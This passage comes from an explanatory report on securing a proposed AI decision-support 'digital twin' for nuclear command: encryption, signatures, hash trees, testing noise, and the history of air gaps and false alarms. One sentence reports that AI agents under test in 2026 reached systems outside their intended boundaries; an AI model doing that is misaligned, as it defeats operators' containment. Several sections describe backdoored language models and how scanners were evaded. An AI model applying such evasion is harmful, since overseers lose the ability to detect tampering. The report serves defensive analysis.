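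A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a single stolen report, because an attacker could use it to make another computer imitate a genuine protected system. A key server that accepted any valid attestation from the manufacturer would then send its secrets to that computer. The twin's operators can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to processors they registered on arrival, and by recording who has opened each server since. Confidential computing is still worth using, because it blocks remote intruders and dishonest administrators who cannot reach the hardware.

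Homomorphic encryption would remove any need to trust the processor. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read, so the submarine report would stay encrypted while the model ran. On ordinary processors, however, such calculations often take thousands of times longer than the same work on readable data. A model that normally answers in five seconds would need about 83 minutes at a thousandfold slowdown and nearly 14 hours at ten-thousandfold. Even the shorter delay is far too long for a missile warning of 15 to 30 minutes, though a small overnight calculation might be practical. Engineers are developing special chips to reduce the slowdown.

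The NSA's 2024 guidance did not give homomorphic encryption general approval for national security systems. The leading methods also rely on structured lattices, so Anthropic's result affects them. After the result was published, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for alternative mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

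### What encryption leaves open

If an attacker poisoned the twin's model during training, encryption would protect the poisoned weights as it protects sound ones. Attestation would also succeed, because the processor would be running the software and weights that the operators had approved. Encryption would also keep a double agent's false report secret and unaltered in transit, and the model would decrypt it along with the genuine ones.

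Encryption also cannot stop authorised users from misusing their access. An analyst allowed to read the submarine report can photograph the screen, and an administrator with access to the key server can unlock the whole store. Separate keys for the weights, the intelligence and the query logs would limit what one person could take. The operators could also require two people to approve any bulk export. Some risk would remain, because the twin is useful only if someone can read the information.

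A compromised computer at either end of a link has the same access as its user. Malware on the official's device could copy or change the twin's answer after decryption. An intruder at either end might also steal the keys, as in the *GPUBreach* experiment.

An outsider who cannot read the traffic may still learn something from its pattern. If the link between a leader's office and the twin is usually quiet at night and suddenly carries hundreds of messages, an observer can guess that the leadership is worried. Operators can hide the change by sending dummy messages so that the link always looks equally busy. This is practical on a fixed cable between two buildings but much harder on a satellite channel with little spare capacity.

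## Checking that the model and its data are unchanged

Pogrebna and colleagues ask for "redundant verification layers", which are useful only if a second check still works when the first fails. Two checks that depend on the same key, file or sensor feed can fail together, so the second may add little protection.

Staff can check a decision-support model's files, test its behaviour, and compare its conclusions with evidence that never passed through it. The table gives a rough judgement of what each check would catch.

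| Problem | File checks | Behaviour tests | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights after approval | Yes | If the new weights behave very differently | If another source covers the same events |
| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | No | Sometimes | If another source covers the same events |
| An officer files a forged report | No | Rarely | If another source covers the same events |
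| Someone alters figures between the model and the screen | Only if the display software's own files change | Only if testers read the same screen | Yes, for anything a sensor can detect |

### Hashes for files and documents

Staff can record the hash of a model's weights file when they approve the model. The computer can then recompute the hash each time it loads the model and block it from running if the hashes differ. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 100-gigabyte file takes 100 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a planning tool, but a warning tool that restarted during an alert would be unavailable for part of a 15-minute warning, so its operators would want a second copy already checked and running.

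The tool's answers depend on its alarm thresholds, system instructions, program code and display software as well as its weights, so the approved list needs a hash for each. Even a harmless conversion changes the hash, such as storing the weights at lower precision to fit smaller hardware. Staff therefore have to approve the converted file as well as the original.

A document store is harder to check because it may hold a million reports and change every day. A single hash of the whole store would show that something had changed, but not which report. A hash tree solves this by hashing each report, then hashing those hashes together in pairs, and repeating this until one hash, the root, remains.

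Suppose a store holds four reports, A to D, with the two-digit hashes 17, 42, 08 and 63. In this toy example, joining two hashes means multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

1. Joining A and B gives 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, so their joint hash is 45.
2. Joining C and D gives 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465, so their joint hash is 65.
3. Joining those two gives 3 × 45 + 7 × 65 = 590, so the root is 90.

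Staff record the root. If somebody later edits report C and its hash becomes 51, the joint hash of C and D becomes 94 and the root becomes 93, which no longer matches the recorded one. Deleting a report also changes the root, so staff can detect a missing report, which is hard to notice by reading.

To check only report C, an inspector needs that report, D's hash (63), the joint hash of A and B (45) and the recorded root. The inspector doesn't need to see the other three reports, so someone without clearance for the whole store could still check part of it. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from two for four reports to about 20 for a million.

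A two-digit root would be useless in practice because about one edit in 100 would leave it unchanged by chance. SHA-384, one of the methods on the NSA's list, produces 96 characters.

Engineers can also build a hash tree over the weights and use it to recheck the copy in memory, one block at a time, while the model runs. This could reveal flipped bits that a check of the stored file would miss. However, an intruder who controls the whole computer could make the checking program report a false match, so another device should do the comparison if possible.

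### What a signature proves

A list of hashes is only as trustworthy as the person who wrote it. Model signing ties the list to a known key-holder:

1. The release team hashes every file the tool needs and puts the hashes in a list with a version number.
2. An authorised person signs the list with a private key, which they keep on a separate device.
3. The twin's computer, which already holds the matching public key, checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.
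4. The computer loads the model only if everything matches and the version number is no lower than the last approved one.

Without the version number, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The program that makes these checks also needs protection. Attestation can provide this by identifying the software that is running.

A valid signature proves a file's origin but doesn't prove that its contents are sound. For example, the US Government Publishing Office's electronic copy of Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) carries a statement, dated August 2024, that nobody has altered the file since the office released it. Yet the public version of the report is incomplete. It covers false warnings on 3 and 6 June 1980 but omits another on 28 May, which Defense Secretary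 Harold Brown had described to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

### Approval by several people

If one person can sign a new model, an adversary only needs to bribe, deceive or steal from that person. Operators can instead configure the computer to require signatures from several key-holders, such as any three of five.

If an adversary has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one key, a system with a single key-holder gives the adversary a 5% chance of being able to approve a false model. Requiring three signatures out of five lowers that chance to about 0.12%, provided that the five keys are equally hard to obtain and stealing one does not help with stealing the others. If each key-holder is unreachable 10% of the time, three signatures will be unavailable about 0.9% of the time, whereas requiring all five would block an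 urgent repair 41% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic if every key-holder relies on the same information. If five officers sign after reading the same contractor's test report, their signatures add little assurance beyond the report itself. It would be better for one officer to confirm the training data, another to run separate tests, and a third to check that the settings match what commanders asked for.

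### Records of where each item came from

A provenance record shows where an item came from, when it arrived, who approved it and what anyone has done to it since. For an intelligence report, the record might list the report's original source, its translator, the officer who filed it, its hash, and every model version trained on it.

These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If an agency discovers that one of its sources has been a double agent for two years, staff can remove all of that source's reports from the document store the same day. Removing their influence from the model's weights is harder. Staff would normally have to retrain without that source or return to a version trained before the first false report, and without records they could not tell which versions were safe.

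Somebody who planted a report would want to delete or backdate its record. Operators can make this difficult by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. They can also store the latest hash with another office. The chain can reveal changes to an entry, but not that an officer entered a false source to begin with.

### How noisy the normal behaviour is

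Staff can use hashes to confirm that the current model is the one they approved, but not that a retrained version still gives sensible advice. To check the advice, testers have to compare answers, which vary a great deal even without tampering.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in eight leading language models. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected 380,560 responses.

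In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that picked either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses.

The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An official who got two different answers to the same question would therefore have no reason to suspect an intruder.

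The nuclear-option rate also depended on the question. It averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points, although most models' rates changed less. Testers who used a slightly different mix of questions each month could easily mistake the change in questions for a change in the model.

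The benchmark gives an idea of how noisy such answers can be, but it did not test any nuclear tool. Its multiple-choice questions had no right answers, and the models had no intelligence reports to consult. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs separate tests.

Part of the variation arises because language models normally pick each word partly by chance, and the researchers left this randomness on. Testers who only want to know whether a model has changed can turn it off, and the same weights should then give nearly identical answers to the same questions. Asking the same 100 questions every hour could then reveal weights corrupted in memory, as long as the corruption affected at least one answer. A retrained model will answer some questions differently anyway, so testers have to decide whether its answers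 overall have shifted by more than chance would explain.

### How many tests reveal a shift

Suppose the approved version recommends a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 15% of test prompts, and testers want to know whether a new version does so more often. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives these numbers:

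| Rate in the new version | Independent prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 16% | About 20,600 |
| 18% | About 2,400 |
| 20% | About 900 |
| 25% | About 250 |

A test with a few hundred prompts would therefore catch a crude change but usually miss a rise from 15% to 18%. Even with 2,400 prompts, it would miss one such rise in five. If staff ran the test every night, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 18 false alarms a year.

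The test calls for 2,400 independent prompts, which are difficult to obtain. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as their unit of analysis because answers to versions of one scenario tend to resemble each other. Repeating the same prompt helps even less. If the correlation between runs is about 0.65, five runs carry roughly as much information as 1.4 separate prompts. The benchmark therefore falls far short with its 76 escalation scenarios, and expert-written scenarios are slow to produce.

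Testers can use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and looking only at the answers that change. If 6.5% of answers moved from non-nuclear to nuclear and 3.5% moved the other way, the overall rise would still be three percentage points, but about 870 prompts would be enough to detect it. This works well only when answers are stable, so a model whose answers often change needs more prompts.

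An average can also hide a targeted change. Suppose tests cover nine countries equally, and tampering raises the nuclear-option rate for one of them from 15% to 42%. The average rises by only three points. Testers who looked at that country separately could detect the change with about 40 prompts per version. But checking all nine countries this way, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. Testers could therefore respond to an alarm by running more tests on that country before concluding that there was tampering.

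Random tests are also a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. At five seconds each, those tests would take one machine about 17 days, which is practical for a yearly release but not for weekly retraining.

The true odds depend on how the attacker built the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour. Random tests are more likely to expose a backdoor like this. Testers can improve their chances further by using real past reports instead of invented questions, since ordinary reporting may well contain the trigger.

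### What backdoor scanners can find

Scanners look for signs of a backdoor before its trigger appears. Models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

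A clean scan would be valuable to a buyer, because if one model in 100 had such a backdoor, it would reduce the chance to about one in 800. The false-alarm result is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged as many as a fifth of clean models could still pass 13 in a row about once in 20 attempts. The scanner also did less well on a more variable backdoor that made models write insecure code, recovering a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested.

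A backdoor that responds to a theme instead of an exact phrase may leave much less for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 samples that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. In a nuclear decision-support model, such a backdoor might respond to any discussion of a blockade, however the analyst phrased it.

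Other scanners examine the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that doesn't run the model. It ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker knew which part of the model the scanner examined and avoided leaving evidence there, the scanner found none of 16 backdoors. In eight of those cases, the attacker filled the scanned area with noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. A government could keep its scanning method secret, but would be unwise to rely on a foreign intelligence service never learning it.

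The scanner in Tanveer (2026), *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several kinds of evidence and correctly labelled four of five altered models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth as suspicious, but it gave all 17 clean models the same label, so the label did not distinguish the fifth model from clean ones. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, and new ones might be harder to classify.

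Another option is to monitor the model's inputs without changing the model. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train to adapt a large model with little computation. A ministry might well use one to fit a commercial model to its own records. In tests on known types of attack, the detector rejected 98.49% of inputs that contained a trigger and accepted 96.59% of clean ones.

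Those are good results, but triggers are rare. If a twin received 500 clean reports a day, the detector would block about 17 of them. If one input in 100,000 contained a trigger, analysts would review roughly 3,400 false alarms for each real one. They would also need a way to release blocked reports quickly, because withholding a genuine warning would help an attacker.

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 99% on models built for such experiments, where guessing would score 50%. These classifiers can work even when the trigger is unknown, but nobody has shown that they would recognise a slight bias in a political assessment. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government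 research programme on hidden backdoors, concludes that detection and removal remain difficult and that developers need defences at every stage of the supply chain.

### Why two kinds of sensor are better than one

Missile warning has relied for decades on comparing independent evidence. This practice, called dual phenomenology, works because satellites detect a rocket's heat and radars detect a solid object, so different things fool each sensor.

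Hart and Goldwater explain that natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface can look like a launch to an infrared satellite. Radars produce different false alarms. In October 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine. Neither the moon nor the falling rocket body would have given off the heat of a rocket motor during launch.

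Ambiguous signals were common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections was an attack. They also held 3,703 routine conferences on other sensor readings and changes to the equipment.

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack takes time and makes missed attacks more likely. If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm 1% of the time and miss a real attack 1% of the time, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises missed attacks to nearly 2%. An adversary who could blind one sensor could also prevent confirmation. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and radars detect it several minutes after satellites do. A missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time. Officers therefore treat a single detection as a reason to investigate,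 and perhaps to protect their forces, while they look for a second.

### 1979: exercise data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack on the United States. Staff had been testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

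NORAD's operators could not tell immediately that the attack was false. Sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers exposed the error, as Brown explained to Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies that could not have occurred in a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

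Brown wrote that officials conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

Investigators never fully explained the error. After four months of work, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce it and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD then built a separate test centre so that staff would no longer test software on the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by GAO, Congress's auditor.

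The digital twin that Pogrebna and colleagues propose could recreate this hazard, because it would combine current intelligence with replays of past crises and invented scenarios. A simulated mobilisation that leaked into the live assessment would look realistic by design. Operators could sign exercise data with one key and live data with another, and set the live system to reject anything signed with the exercise key. They should also keep the two kinds of data on separate machines, because one wrong setting could make the live system accept exercise data.

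### 1980: a faulty chip

The false warnings of May and June 1980 began in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. Crews went to their bombers and started the engines. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's display received its information by another route and never showed an attack, so its staff could not see what their computer was sending out. The alert at SAC lasted about half an hour.

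According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded that the data was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. A random fault produces such contradictions, but a competent intruder would send every command post the same believable attack. Only the comparison with the sensors would then expose the deception, which makes the 1979 alarm the closer parallel to deliberate tampering.

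NORAD's first repair, a program to stop the false messages, did not catch the error when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The cause was never quite certain because, as Brown told Carter, the suspect chip would not fail again under tests.

Later changes were more thorough. NORAD stopped using attack messages to test its lines and installed a display of what it was transmitting. It also added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data used to produce it. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

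NORAD also added cyclic redundancy checks, which attach a short number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect errors. These work well against noise on a line, but an intruder who alters a message can calculate a new number to match. A signature prevents that. However, a signature would not have helped in 1980 if the computer had added it after the chip inserted the 2s, because it would have protected the wrong numbers. Similarly, a signature on a decision-support model's answer protects it only against changes made after signing.

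Brown took some comfort that people had recognised the false data each time, but the political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have launched bombers or gone further if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more tense. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* summarises testimony from September 1985 in which the auditors said that false events had continued after the repairs.

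### Why a second model may add little

A government might try to copy this approach by running two AI models and trusting a conclusion only when both agree. If each model is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a common cause, such as an incorrect report that both received. These shared errors make both models fail in 0.1% of cases. Each model's remaining errors occur in 0.9% of cases and coincide by chance in another 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the rate for independent models.

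| Share of errors with a common cause | Both models wrong together |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1.00% |

These figures understate the disadvantage. Two models that fail independently will often give different wrong answers, and the disagreement warns the user, whereas a false report shared by both models is likely to lead them to the same wrong answer. The table also describes accidents, but an adversary can deliberately target whatever the models share. If both search the same document store, a single set of forged reports might mislead both.

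Using models from different companies helps, but many companies train on much of the same public text. Their models also disagree for reasons other than tampering. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found significant differences in escalation advice for 27 of the 28 pairs, but no significant differences on whether states should seek nuclear weapons. Checking one model against another would therefore raise frequent alarms about escalation advice and almost none about advice on seeking nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone had tampered with either model.

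AI could still help with confirmation if it does not replace the separate sources. Agahi describes proposals to use AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, and to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones. She also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. None of these uses would weaken dual phenomenology as long as officials still receive the original sensor reports separately.

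The best second check may be a much simpler program. Software that calculates a missile's path from radar data using fixed equations shares little with a language model, and engineers can test it against recorded flights. It would do less than the model. NORAD's backup computer also did less in 1980, when operators lost some of the displays they used for detailed assessment. No such program exists for judging a foreign leader's intentions, so the independent check has to be an analyst who reads the original reports before seeing the model's answer.

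## Running the model offline on an isolated device

Pogrebna and colleagues suggest that running a twin offline on a device may ease the problems they otherwise want to solve with encryption and verification. The suggestion has some merit, because an adversary can't record traffic that never crosses a link. But they give it only one sentence in the brief, and people use "offline" for at least three arrangements that stop different attacks.

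### Three meanings of "offline"

A classified network is a private network that carries secret data and may have thousands of users. It is cut off from the internet, though seldom completely. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes the US military's secret and top-secret networks as having "only the thinnest of connections" to the internet. An enclave is a small group of computers with its own boundary, a short list of users and one or two controlled gateways to the larger network. A single isolated device has no cable or radio link to anything, so data reaches it only when somebody carries it there. Engineers call this lack of connection an air gap, but they often use the term for all three arrangements.

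| Arrangement | Attacks it removes | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Classified network | Direct attacks from the internet, and remote changes by a supplier | Attacks from other computers on the network, programs sharing the same hardware, interception of its links |
| Separate enclave | Most attacks from the rest of the classified network | Attacks through the gateway, and by the enclave's own users |
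| Single device | All live remote access, interception of traffic, theft over a network | Infected files that staff carry in, theft of the device, tampering by anyone who can touch it |

None of these arrangements removes a backdoor that the supplier delivered with the model, or a forged report that a trusted officer files.

Physically disconnecting a device also isolates it more reliably than a software setting does, since AI agents under test in 2026 reached systems outside their intended boundaries. An enclave with its own machines therefore deserves more trust than one that shares servers with the larger network and relies on software to keep the two apart.

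### Commercial models on classified networks

Nearly all documented deployments of commercial AI are of the first kind. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover networks the Pentagon rates at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks hold data classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term and reports that some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts.

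DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official purpose as "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists supporting decision-making among the aims. That could cover many kinds of decision support, but Edwards mentions no nuclear use.

Commercial models on classified networks run in data centres with racks of processors, so they can be very large. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply computing environments as well as AI, which lets the Pentagon use existing secure clouds. Oracle alone runs 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, and its services extend to top-secret and special-access work.

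A customer on the same networks can replace a model quickly. Anthropic's Claude was one of the few models available in classified settings until a contract dispute, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is contesting in court. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of which company made the model.

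On a network, staff can make such a change at a few central servers, but with isolated devices they would have to visit each one. However, a device that already holds the weights would keep working during a dispute with the supplier, because the supplier could not switch it off.

AI on controlled networks also lacks some of the features that make commercial AI useful. One official told Vincent that work taking 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate about an unclassified platform. But both missing features depend on connections to other software, and an isolated device would have even fewer connections.

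Moving from a classified network to a single device also narrows the choice of models. Nvidia's Nemotron models are open, so a ministry can copy, inspect and modify them. A company with a closed model would have to hand over its weights, probably its most valuable asset, for use on a machine it could not supervise. Reflection is also working on open models but had not released one when it signed its agreement, according to TechSpot.

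### How much model one device can hold

To run a model quickly, a device has to keep the weights in its processor's memory. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and can compress it to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
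| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The Nvidia A6000, the workstation card in the Rowhammer experiments, has 48 gigabytes of memory. It could hold a 70-billion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight, with 13 gigabytes to spare. Compression may change some of the model's answers, so testers would have to examine the version that officials will use.

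The spare memory limits how much text the model can read at once. In one common design of this size, each word fragment takes up about a third of a megabyte while the model is working. Thirteen gigabytes would hold about 40,000 fragments, or roughly 30,000 words of English, which is about 75 reports of 400 words each. If 500 reports arrive in a day, the device can't read them all together and has to search for the relevant ones. An attacker could exploit this by planting documents written to rank highly in the search.

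Speed is a smaller problem. A model of this kind has to read nearly all its weights from memory to produce each word fragment. The A6000 can read 768 gigabytes a second, so 35 gigabytes of weights allow at most about 22 fragments a second. An answer of 600 words, or about 800 fragments, would take at least 36 seconds, plus the time to read the question and the reports. That is tolerable for planning, and a shorter answer might be fast enough for a 15-minute warning.

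The four-bit version of a trillion-weight model fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory. Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts and needs strong cooling. A command building can supply that power and cooling more easily than an aircraft or a field headquarters. The server can still be a single device with no network connection. A portable counterpart would have to use a smaller model, or one for a narrow task such as calculating trajectories, which needs far less memory.

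### How malware has crossed air gaps

In the best-documented failures of isolation, staff probably carried the malicious code across the gap themselves without knowing it.

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified systems at US Central Command. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Lynn called the incident "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever". The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

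Some of the people who removed the worm doubted parts of this account. They told Shachtman that investigators never established who was responsible or whether any information had got out. The worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007, and the classified networks' limited connections to the internet would have made it hard for the worm to send anything to its makers. Lynn agreed that the worm was not a very capable threat, but said his point was that even a weak one had got in.

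In a speech summarised by CHDS, a homeland-security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Lynn admitted that before 2008 officials "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". They trusted the air gap, so they had not prepared for anything to cross it. Gen. Kevin Chilton, who then commanded STRATCOM, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. A nuclear command with isolated devices would need an exact list of them, with the software version on each, before an infection occurred.

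Stuxnet attacked the controls of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that it would have had to arrive on a removable drive, and that staff might have carried it in unknowingly. Langner (2013), who analysed the code, writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the first version probably travelled on an engineer's portable computer or in a settings file on a USB stick. A later version could copy itself through trusted networks.

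The Stuxnet campaign lasted for years. According to Symantec, the earliest known version was in development by November 2005 and existed by November 2007. A Belarusian antivirus company found the later version in 2010. The attackers seem to have started with organisations around their target. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reports that Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five Iranian organisations attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. Contractors who prepare data for an isolated nuclear device would be natural targets for a similar attack.

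Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not prove it was the cause, because these centrifuges often broke anyway.

For decision support, the false readings Stuxnet showed operators matter more than the number of machines it broke. Its first version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the screens and automatic alarms during an attack, so the plant appeared to be running normally. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the malware closed valves in only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operator suspicious. The plant's isolation did not expose the false readings. To detect them,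 someone would have had to compare the screens with an instrument that did not report through the infected controllers.

Langner thinks the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet shows that people misunderstood the attack. He has a point, since Natanz already had an air gap. The gap still made the attack harder, because the attackers had to reach computers and files that plant staff would bring in as part of their work, and they could not easily adjust the code once it was inside.

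Attackers have since overcome that second difficulty. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), a report by the Slovak security company ESET, describes an espionage group that attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. ESET detected the group's tools there in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a second set of tools. ESET could not find out how either intrusion began and did not attribute the group to a state.

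The group's code travelled on USB drives that staff used on both connected and isolated computers. The drives carried information about the isolated machine out and new programs back in, which gave the attackers a two-way link to a computer with no network connection. Each exchange might take days, depending on how often somebody moved the drive, but spies seeking documents can tolerate that delay. The obvious countermeasure is a rule that no drive used on the isolated computer may return to a connected one.

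ESET notes that breaking into an isolated network takes much more effort than breaking into a connected one, and that when it wrote, only well-resourced groups had developed tools for it. Isolation therefore keeps out most criminals and amateurs. It is less reassuring for a nuclear command, whose likely attackers are the intelligence services of other nuclear states. Nobody can calculate how often isolation fails, because the public record includes only intrusions that someone discovered and disclosed.

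### Leakage through radio, sound and light

Researchers have also shown that an infected computer can send data across an air gap without a removable drive. Malware can vary the machine's activity so that its electronics give off radio signals, its fans or speakers make a pattern of sounds, or its indicator lights flicker. A nearby receiver turns the pattern back into data. The table gives rough limits on data rate and distance from laboratory demonstrations. The highest rates are generally not possible at the longest distances.

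| Signal | Data rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, including ultrasound | Less than one to about 200 bits a second | One to about 20 metres |
| Radio | One to about 1,000 bits a second | One to about 30 metres |
| Indicator lights | Up to a few thousand bits a second | Tens of metres with a clear view |

A channel carrying 1,000 bits a second would take about a quarter of a second to send a 256-bit encryption key, about 48 seconds to send a 1,000-word report, and nearly nine years to send the 35-gigabyte model. These channels therefore threaten keys, query logs and short assessments, but stealing the disk would be a more practical way to obtain the model's weights.

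All these methods require malware already on the isolated computer to select the data and turn it into a signal. The attacker must also place a receiver within range, perhaps by infecting a phone that a visitor carries in. Banning phones, covering windows and removing speakers removes much of this risk. Even without malware, screens and cables give off faint signals that sensitive equipment can sometimes read, and governments have long used shielded rooms to contain them.

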